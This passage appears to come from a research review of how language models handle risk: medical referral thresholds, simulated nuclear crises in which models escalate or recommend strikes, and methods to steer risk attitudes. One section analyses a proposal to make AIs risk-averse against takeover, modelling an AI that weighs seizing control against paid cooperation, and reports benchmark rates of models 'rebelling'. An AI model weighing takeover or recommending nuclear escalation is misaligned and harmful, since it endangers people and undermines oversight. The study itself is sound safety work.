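An earlier experiment suggests that adding the correct probability to the prompt and checking whether the over-referral stops can be a misleading way to separate the two causes. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) let four models diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, which is reasonable if deferring seems to have no downside. But they became more decisive when the prompt included a probability, even one that the same model had given earlier. That repeated number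 added no information about the patient, so it must have changed how the models chose.

Asking a model for its threshold doesn't work well either. The costs the models reported explained only 24–58% of their decisions, while the costs researchers inferred from those decisions explained 61–82%.

A cleaner experiment would keep the patient's symptoms the same and vary the prompt's figures for how common the condition is among such patients and how harmful each error is. One copy of the model would state the probability that the patient has the condition, and another would decide whether to refer. The true probability would have to come from real patients or from a case built so that Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose the harms put the threshold for referral at 10%, but the model starts to refer when the true probability is only 4%. If it states a probability of 10% at that point, it is inflating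 the probability but applying the right threshold, whereas a stated 4% would mean that its threshold is too low. The triage experiments above did not vary the prevalence in this way, although Jhang's results suggest that recent models would adjust to it if the prompt stated it clearly.

### Do models follow stated costs?

Capable models adjust their decisions when a prompt states how bad each kind of error is. In the triage experiment by Yamin and colleagues, the prompts ranged from treating a missed emergency as 100 times worse than an unnecessary visit to treating it as 100 times less bad. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did too when they could reason first, but hardly changed their thresholds when they couldn't. The Claude models shifted their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the most extreme ratios.

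Smolin and Wilder stated the same thresholds for kidney testing in three ways. For example, a threshold of 10% became an instruction to test above 10%, a statement that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless test, or a bet that wins nine points or loses one. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail, came closest to the thresholds in all three versions. Weaker models often acted only at higher probabilities when the choice was a bet. The researchers note that risk aversion could explain that difference, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

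Older open models did much worse. Liu and colleagues gave four of them the records of 768 patients and asked whether each patient's risk of diabetes was high or low. With no stated costs, the models rated 51–72% of the patients without diabetes as high-risk. The researchers then varied the relative cost of missed cases and false alarms, using three different wordings. The models responded correctly to increases in each cost in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Both used the original wording, and the same models failed with the paraphrases. The models had to answer immediately, which may explain some of the failures. The question is also ambiguous, because "high risk" can describe the patient rather than recommend an action, and a patient's risk doesn't depend on the cost of a missed case.

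A hospital can also use software to set the threshold instead of leaving it to the model, much as Raven-Agent's software sets the stake. Yamin and colleagues suggest that doctors review a sample of local cases and decide how bad each error is. Software then finds the threshold for the model's stated probabilities that would have led to the least harm in that sample. The method works even if all the probabilities are too high, as long as the model ranks patients well. But the hospital would have to recheck the threshold whenever its mix of patients changed, because a stated 30% might mean something different in a flu epidemic than in a quiet summer.

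## How much risk of escalation do models accept in simulated military crises?

A leader in a military crisis faces the same kind of threshold as a doctor deciding whether to treat, but the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose that escalating gains 10 if the opponent yields and costs 1,000 if war follows, while holding back costs 5. If p is the chance that escalating leads to war, its expected value is:

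10(1 − p) − 1,000p = 10 − 1,010p

Escalating has a better expected value than −5 only if the chance of war is below 15/1,010, or about 1.5%. Escalation usually works even when it is a bad bet. If the chance of war is 3%, twenty such crises in a row will pass without a war 54% of the time, so a run of successes is weak evidence that the gamble was sound.

Suppose the chance of war is 3% and a model recommends escalation. The model may be risk-neutral but estimate the chance at only 1%. Or it may estimate the chance correctly but be risk-seeking, treating the loss of 1,000 as if it were 300, which raises its threshold to 15/310, or 4.8%. An error of two percentage points rarely matters in a coin-flip gamble, but here it reverses the risk-neutral model's choice.

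The acceptable risk of war also depends on the expected loss from holding back. If restraint means certain defeat, with a loss of 100 instead of 5, a risk-neutral chooser should accept up to a 10.9% chance of war. So a model that accepts more risk when it is losing hasn't necessarily changed its attitude to risk.

### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play out two weeks in a simulated world of eight nations. In each run, one model controlled all eight. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers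 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of this experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried lower temperatures and short additions to the prompt, and ran ten games with each.

| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.4 |
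| Temperature 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.3 |
| Fifty-word summary of research on escalation | 5.9 |
| Private notes on balancing goals against risks | 4.6 |
| Private notes on how to de-escalate | 2.8 |

The temperature result is the most informative about risk. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely choices rarer without telling the model to be careful, so some of the original escalation probably came from chance in sampling rather than a settled preference. A single unlikely choice can also raise the escalation score sharply, because a nuclear attack adds 60 points while a peace negotiation subtracts only 2.

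Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one small model in one scenario, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They also acknowledge that their game didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals. Holding back has downsides in a real crisis, so a lower escalation score doesn't necessarily mean better advice.

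### Two models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached different levels of escalation, as a share of its 14 appearances (a game against itself counts twice).

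| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games, which Payne reports as nuclear use in 95% of games. This may be a slight overstatement, because a threat to destroy cities ranks above a limited strike, so a model that only made the threat would also count. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice but never chose it. It had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program escalated both to all-out war because it simulated accidents by sometimes raising a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. Gemini reached all-out war once, deliberately.

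GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without one, its median highest action was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the median fell between threatening the opponent's cities and issuing a final warning, and it won six of eight games. Claude's median hardly changed. In one game, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win a whole mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

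This resembles the long shots that models took when they were far behind in Payne's earlier experiments on prospect theory. But the threshold also predicts it, because holding back does little harm when more turns remain but loses the game on the last turn. Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline can overcome, though he notes that he can't prove this from outside OpenAI.

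The deadlines also came with more alarming stories. One prompt described an imminent nuclear attack and included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another, in which defeat meant the end of the regime, included the words "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. The mining game is better evidence that the deadline itself had an effect, because its prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons as a solution.

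### Did the models misjudge the danger?

Payne's study recorded the models' forecasts of their opponents' next actions, so their beliefs can be examined separately from what they did. On a scale from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, but its overestimates and underestimates roughly cancelled out. Claude still made strategic threats more often than the other models, so consistently underestimating its opponents doesn't explain its escalation. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' actions by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated them by 55.

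A model that underestimates its opponent may escalate too readily because it expects the opponent to yield, or may see no need to respond because it expects the opponent to stay calm. GPT-5.2 mostly made the second mistake in the games without a deadline. In a game with a deadline, Gemini made a serious error when it dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 struck.

But these forecasts don't include the chance of war if the model escalates, which is needed for the threshold. Both sides moved at the same time, so each model predicted one move by its opponent, not the consequences of its own. When a model took a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time. A model may have escalated because it overestimated that chance, or because it estimated it correctly and accepted the risk. Asking each model for the chance of all-out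 war after each available action would help distinguish these explanations.

The game's payoffs also differ from those in the example. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but all-out war ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. The game had no separate penalty for killing millions of people. A model playing to win therefore had little reason to treat nuclear war as a loss of 1,000.

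The models never chose any of the eight concessions, even when they were losing. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the same rules may explain it. A model that conceded would lose territory to any opponent that acted more forcefully, so avoiding concessions was often good play.

### A strike without the risk

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country that could launch a nuclear strike on an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory and retaliation was impossible, so the models had no odds to weigh. In one version the country was losing and could win only by launching, and in another it was already certain to win. The prompt described the decision as a move in an academic game and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model answered 30 times in each version and language. The table shows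 how often four of the models launched.

| Model | Losing, English | Already winning, English | Already winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Launching was the safe option here, so a launch doesn't show that a model is risk-seeking. In one answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 justified its strike by writing that it "eliminates all residual risk". That reasoning is cautious about losing the game but gives no weight to the people killed. When Sonnet reasoned in English in the already-winning version, it launched in 1 of the 13 answers whose reasoning included moral words and 11 of the 17 whose reasoning didn't. Touchent chose the list of words after reading the answers, so this comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that the models differed in which outcomes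 they treated as bad.

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of answers when told to reason in English, 37% when told to reason in Japanese, and 40% when given no instruction about language. The odds and payoffs were the same in all three cases, so a stable attitude to risk cannot explain these differences.

### One recommendation at a time

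*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), uses real countries and a much larger set of questions. Experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about escalation, and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model advises one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The researchers asked eight models every question five times, with the options in random order.

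The scenarios have no correct answers. The main score is the share of answers that choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, with every scenario weighted equally. It ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Almost all of these answers were threats, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model, so its average level of aggression would be misleading.

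The models often answered the same question differently. All five of a model's answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers were to questions on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. As in the temperature experiment, some of the apparent risk-taking is variation between answers. But consistent models were not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini was the most consistent and also chose nuclear use most often.

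The models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. The difference could be reasonable because countries have different nuclear policies, and the models referred to these policies in a sample of answers. A model might also be predicting what North Korea would do instead of advising it. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike had a smaller effect. The rate rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models.

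GPT-5.2 took part in all three nuclear experiments, with very different results. It chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers on the benchmark but launched in at least 93% of its answers in every version of Touchent's experiment. In Payne's games, it reached the tactical level in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. Some of the difference arises because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn and its choices were independent, it would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. The rest probably comes from differences in the rules, goals and wording. Scale AI, which built the benchmark with a Washington think tank, warns in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

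### Does the game cause the escalation?

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that models often escalate because of how the simulation is set up. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries in which the models wrote their own moves and set their own goals. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

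They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether their first two versions were calmer than Payne's games because of the missing goals or the freely written moves. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model and scenario, varying the goals and the move format separately. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer a different explanation, based on training data. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on this material will have seen much less text about how to accept a defeat. The two explanations are compatible, because a goal of winning may lead a model to draw on the strategy texts.

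Limiting models to a fixed list of options seems to be a smaller problem. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all subjects, most of the alternatives they gave combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. But real diplomacy depends on such conditions. For example, a leader can offer to withdraw if the other side does too, which is neither escalating nor giving in.

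Payne's models also played assigned characters, which may have affected how much they escalated. One leader was cautious, with a moderate tolerance for risk, and the other was unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, with a high tolerance for risk. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a good reason to think the models really differ, but it doesn't show how much they would have escalated without the characters. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024), changing the leaders' personalities changed how often a crisis between two invented countries ended in armed conflict.

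A fictional framing can also change a model's answer. Touchent measured launch rates in a game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A model may also behave differently if it recognises the crisis as a test.

Most of these experiments lack a human comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is an exception, comparing models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts', but the game had no nuclear options. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his experiments remarkably high by historical standards, but historical leaders faced real destruction. A fairer comparison would be with people playing the same game under the same rules, who might also use nuclear weapons if that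 helped them win.

Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, reports closer agreement between model and human decisions. In his simulations of a war over Taiwan and a wider conflict, sides tended to start using nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, and nuclear use usually stayed limited. Exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold. But Keay had given the model insights from wargames, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

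### Advice to real commanders

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence those decisions by summarising intelligence or drafting options. Comparisons within one experiment are more informative about that use than the headline escalation rates. If a model's advice changes when someone repeats the question or changes the language it reasons in, a commander has reason to distrust a single answer, whatever the right answer is.

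Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton, has said that planners may have stronger reasons to rely on AI when they have very little time, as Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*. Payne's deadlines don't quite reproduce that situation, because they made defeat final after a certain number of turns but didn't give the model less time to think. A missile warning that may be false would be a different test, because waiting a few minutes could reveal that there was no attack.

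The experiments cannot show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, or whether a commander would follow the recommendation. Nuclear crises are also too rare for anyone to check whether a model's estimate of the danger is accurate enough. A hospital can compare a model's probabilities with what happened to its patients, but a government would need hundreds of comparable nuclear crises to tell a 1% chance of war from a 3% chance in the same way.

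## Can training or instructions set a model's risk attitude?

In some of the crisis simulations, the model had instructions to win or to play a leader who enjoyed taking risks, and either instruction may have made it escalate. Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to change how much risk a model takes. A developer can also add examples of the desired choices to the prompt, train the model further, or alter its internal activity while it runs.

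### Instructions and characters

A model continues the text it receives, and text that describes a bold investor usually goes on to describe bold choices. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. With a neutral prompt, all six scored "average". Changing the tone of the prompt shifted the scores, especially in models trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 26 with a neutral prompt, 42 with a bold one and 15 with a cautious one. The version without instruction training ranged only from 21 to 31.

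Wang and colleagues misleadingly describe the average scores as risk-neutral. One test question offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option has the highest expected value, $5,000, so a risk-neutral chooser would take it, and the test would score that answer as the most risk-seeking.

A prompt can easily make a model bolder or more cautious, but setting a particular level of boldness is harder. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, asked GPT-4o for its certainty equivalents and found it close to risk-neutral. They then used lists of adjectives to assign it characters ranging from low to high on each of the "Big Five" personality traits. Openness to experience had the largest effect on its attitude to risky gains, with a correlation of 0.63 between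 openness and the prospect-theory exponent for gains. But no character made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains or risk-averse for losses. Openness also raised the exponent for losses, so the more open characters may simply have made choices closer to expected value. In the older GPT-4-Turbo, more openness lowered both exponents.

Describing a risk attitude directly seems to work better than assigning a Big Five personality. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compared Big Five characters with statements about risk, such as "You generally see risk-taking as unwise and prefer to avoid it." Risk-taking rose with the intended level in both cases, but the Big Five characters produced a narrower range of risk-taking and also changed how the models learned from experience. Even a well-described character may not be enough for complex decisions. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk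 Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) found that models chose sensibly for an assigned character in simple cases but did worse in complex ones.

Instructions that don't mention risk can also change a model's risk attitude. In the investment games described earlier, telling models to set themselves a goal nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate.

### Training on the right choices

To get more precise control, Wang and colleagues chose six target attitudes and wrote each as a formula. One was logarithmic utility, which leads to the Kelly stake, and another was strongly risk-seeking. They generated pairs of lotteries and recorded which lottery a chooser following each formula would pick, with some randomness in the choices.

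They first put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt and asked the models to follow the pattern. The models agreed with the target no more often with 40 examples than with none. Models can copy a simple preference from a few examples, as they did with the invented currencies, but this task required them to infer a curve from the choices and apply it to new numbers.

Training on the choices worked much better. Wang and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, which makes the right answer more probable, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which widens the gap between the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. On new pairs of lotteries, the models agreed with the target in 58–97% of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 85–98% after DPO. DPO often came close to the maximum, because the choices were partly random and the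 target formula itself predicted only 94–99.9% of them. With four lotteries instead of two, agreement after DPO was 71–94%.

These figures include many easy pairs, where choosers with quite different risk attitudes would agree. A stricter test would use only pairs that the target chooser finds almost equally good.

Training for another purpose can also change a model's risk attitude. Ge and colleagues found that versions of a model trained for mathematics or reasoning come closer to maximizing expected value in their choices.

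### Changing internal activity

Adding a pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, known as activation steering, leaves the trained model unchanged. The difficulty is finding the right pattern. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, derived one from the model's own choices. They had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100, kept the winner, and replaced the loser with a new random gamble. If the chance of switching to the new gamble is

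value of new gamble / (value of new gamble + value of old gamble)

then over a long series, the model holds each gamble in proportion to its value. After 3,000 choices, the researchers had a map of which gambles the model liked. They recorded its activity as it judged how appealing each gamble was, and used a regression to find the pattern that best predicted the map.

Adding this pattern made Gemma choose the risky option more often in four classic gambles, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A simpler pattern, the difference between the activity for words like "danger" and words like "safety", had little effect. This suggests that a model's associations with the word "risk" are largely separate from what makes it take risks. The method requires access to the model's internals, so customers of most commercial models can't use it.

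The pattern also changed how Gemma described risky behaviour. When steered towards risk, it more often used phrases such as "slightly risky" and "a minor offense". Similarly, the most risk-seeking model that Wang and colleagues trained rated dangerous activities as less risky than their other models did. In both cases, the intervention may have changed the model's beliefs about danger as well as its preferences. A model advising a client who is willing to take more risk should recommend riskier investments without describing them as safe.

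### Does training for good behaviour make models cautious?

Training models to be harmless, helpful and honest may also make them more risk-averse. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models with five tasks, repeating each task 100 times. The models differed widely, and those that ranked as safer on an outside leaderboard tended to be more cautious. But safety rank explained only about 9% of the variation in risk rank on the two tasks reported in most detail.

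The researchers then trained five models on 178 short examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. They concentrated on Mistral-7B because it had received little such training. Its accuracy on ethics questions rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, and it took much less risk.

| Task | Scale | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0 to 10 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| Amount staked on a risky bet | $0 to $10 | $5.65 | $1.05 |
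| Choice among six gambles | 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Investment in a stock fund instead of bonds | 0 to 10 | 5.8 | 3.5 |

The largest change is the hardest to interpret because the bet's wording is ambiguous. The bet had a 33% chance "to win two and a half times the amount you bet" and a 67% chance of losing the stake. If the winnings come on top of the stake, the bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, and a risk-neutral player should stake all $10. If the winnings include the stake, the bet loses about 17 cents per dollar on average, and that player should stake nothing.

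Ouyang and colleagues estimate that, across the five models, a rise of 10 percentage points in ethics scores reduces risk appetite by 2–8 percentage points. At the upper end, a model whose ethics score rises from 50% to 60% would stake 81 cents less of its $10.

The researchers changed the models themselves, so the experiment is good evidence that this training made Mistral more cautious, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in general. Each model answered 500 times per task but provided only one change in ethics score, so the estimate is based on only five data points. Mistral had one of the largest falls in risk-taking and strongly influences the estimate. GPT-4o, which already scored above 90% on ethics, barely changed on either measure.

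It is also unclear whether better ethics caused the caution. The word "risk" in the examples can't explain it, since the helpfulness and honesty sets don't contain the word and training on either had a similar effect. But after training, Mistral's score on a test of recognising sentiment also fell from 70% to 17%, and it nearly stopped responding to instructions about risk. When told to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, the original put 7.2, 4.3 and 3.6 into the stock fund, while the trained version put in 3.9, 3.4 and 3.6. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot easily undo the caution. However, the trained model also failed to become more cautious when asked, so it may have become worse at following instructions. A copy trained only on harmlessness still followed instructions about risk well, staking $9.00 of its $10 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told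 to be risk-averse. Training another copy on 178 answers about an unrelated subject would help show how much of the change came from the ethical content.

Ouyang and colleagues worry that overcautious models will lead companies to invest too little. To test this, they had versions of Mistral read the transcripts of large US companies' earnings calls and predict whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending, on a scale from −1 to 1. The original model's average score was 0.124, and the fully trained version's was 0.001. Scores from the original and from versions trained on a single quality helped predict actual spending, but the fully trained version's scores did not do so reliably. The practical loss was small, though, because the researchers' statistical model, which also used facts such as a company's cash flow and debt, explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever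 version's scores it included.

Risk aversion is a doubtful explanation for these forecasts. A company's planned spending is a matter of fact, and a cautious investor has no reason to expect a lower figure. The scores also fell close to zero in all five models, including GPT-4o, whose risk attitude had hardly changed. A score of zero meant either "no change" or "no information is provided", so the trained models may have more often declined to make a forecast.

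### Making an AI cautious on purpose

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that AI should be risk-averse as protection against a takeover. Suppose a future AI has goals that its developers did not intend and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of the world. If it is risk-neutral about money and other resources, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation the better choice. But if each additional dollar matters less to it than the last, a small payment may be enough.

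They recommend a particular utility function, constant absolute risk aversion, in which w is the AI's wealth in dollars:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

With α = 0.01, a 50% chance of $100 has a certainty equivalent of about $38 and a risk premium of $12. This utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of owning the universe is worth at most 0.5. Suppose that people offer the AI x dollars to cooperate and that it thinks there is a 51% chance they will pay. The offer is worth

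0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

which exceeds 0.5 when x is about $394. Paid as a wage, that is roughly 10 cents a day, assuming the AI discounts future money at 10% a year.

The argument holds only if the AI thinks people are more likely to pay than a takeover is to succeed, so risk aversion would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain of winning. Too much risk aversion is also dangerous. With α = 1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept the 51% chance of $394.

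Developers can only afford to train an AI with small real payments, so its caution would have to carry over to stakes larger than any in its training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to test this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The model could "cooperate" by choosing a likely moderate prize or "rebel" by choosing a less likely but far larger one.

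| Method | "Cooperate" choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Activation steering | 39% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some ties between options | about 70% |

The untrained model's 2% is what we would expect if it chose by expected value. The improvement is large, but the trained model still takes the gamble about 30% of the time. If each choice were independent, it would have about a 3% chance (0.7¹⁰) of making ten such choices without rebelling. Even a model that cooperated 99.9% of the time would have only a 37% chance of making a thousand without rebelling. Failures might instead cluster in certain kinds of situation, which would make them easier to find and correct. Zhang and colleagues say the caution is not yet consistent enough to rely on.

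The benchmark states the odds, but a real AI would have to estimate its chance of a successful takeover, and an overconfident one might rebel despite being risk-averse. Choosing a large prize from a list is also very different from attempting a takeover. And the proposal assumes that an AI has goals stable enough to bargain with. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers dispute this.

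In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on four newer models, two Qwen and two Gemma. Some of them seemed to have learned an answer format as much as a risk attitude. When asked to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a list of options, the trained models often answered in the old format and put the whole budget into the gamble.

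As an alternative, the researchers trained models to adopt a character. They wrote a description with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and gave it to one copy of the model. A second copy answered open-ended questions about uncertain decisions without the description, and was trained to bring its word probabilities closer to those of the first. None of the questions listed two options with numerical odds. On reworded versions of the benchmark, the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time with the best characters, compared with 46–57% with the older methods. For the two Gemma models, the older methods worked as well or better.

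Statements about what the model is like worked better than rules for particular situations. But the training also increased all four models' preference for immediate rewards. That matters for a plan that relies on future wages, although a discount rate ten times higher would raise the 10 cents a day only to about a dollar. Gemma-4-31B also became too cautious on every question where the target chooser would be nearly indifferent.

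### Which attitude should a model have?

Caution is easiest to defend when a loss would be irreversible or would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. But a developer has to specify which losses the model should be cautious about. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 justified a nuclear strike as a way to remove the remaining risk of losing. Making that model more risk-averse without changing what it counted as a loss could have made it more likely to choose the strike.

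As the restaurant and betting examples showed, a risk-neutral model suits a company that makes many small, separate decisions, but not a person who keeps staking the same money or could not absorb a large loss. A risk-neutral model's choices are also easier to check, because a tester can calculate the right answer without knowing anything about the user.

For advice about someone's own money, there is a good case for matching the user's attitude to risk, within limits that protect other people. Ouyang and colleagues say that no attitude to risk is right or wrong, and a model with one fixed attitude would give many clients unsuitable advice. Wang and colleagues suggest surveying a client or company to estimate its utility function and then training a model to follow it. That may be practical for a bank but hardly for each of its customers. A prompt is easier but less precise. It may be better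 to have the model estimate the odds and let ordinary software apply the client's utility function, much as Raven-Agent's software calculates the stake. The client could then choose to take more risk without making the model underestimate it.

Thornley and MacAskill's proposal concerns the resources an AI controls for itself, so in principle the same AI could be very cautious about its own pay and still follow a client's wishes. With α = 0.01, an AI prefers a sure $70 to a 50% chance of $1 million. That preference is useful if the money is the AI's own, but it would be terrible advice for most clients. Limiting the caution to the AI's own money may be difficult, because Dhoot and colleagues found that the caution they trained into the Gemma models also affected choices about a user's money, though more weakly.

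## Does a risk attitude measured in one setting hold in another?

A developer who trains a model to be cautious, or chooses one because it did well on a test of caution, needs it to stay cautious in other settings. Among people, someone who gambles with money may take no chances with their health. In a benchmark published with the research organisation Rethink Priorities in November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues tested how consistent the risk attitudes of nine models are: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B. The models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of a low or a high payoff. The researchers varied the wording, the stakes, who would benefit, what the payoff could be used for, and the story around the choice.

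### Changes of wording

In the basic test, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, so its expected value is 10. The researchers wrote 37 versions of this prompt, including one in legal language and one in the style of a detective novel. They also tried 30 added sentences, such as "It is a Tuesday." Most of these changes give no reason to value the tokens differently. The table shows how much the certainty equivalents of four models varied, in tokens. (Grok 4.6 is not one of the nine models in the main comparison.)

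| Model | Same prompt repeated | Rewritten | Sentence added | Options swapped | Offers shown together or separately | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for repeated prompts are standard deviations, and the rest are the largest differences between versions, so a higher number always means a less stable model. Opus 5 was by far the least stable model in Mikaelson and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it is "substantially more stable" than the others.

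On the same test, the certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. It rose less steadily for the smaller versions, and the smallest became more cautious before also reaching about 9.5 with GPT-5.6.

A risk-neutral model can get a value of 9.5, slightly below the gamble's average of 10 tokens, because the sure amounts were whole numbers of tokens. When the sure amount is 10, the two options are equally good on average, so the model can choose either. If it refuses the gamble at 10 but takes it at 9, the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between. The test therefore can't tell a certainty equivalent of 9.1 from one of 9.9.

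### Higher stakes

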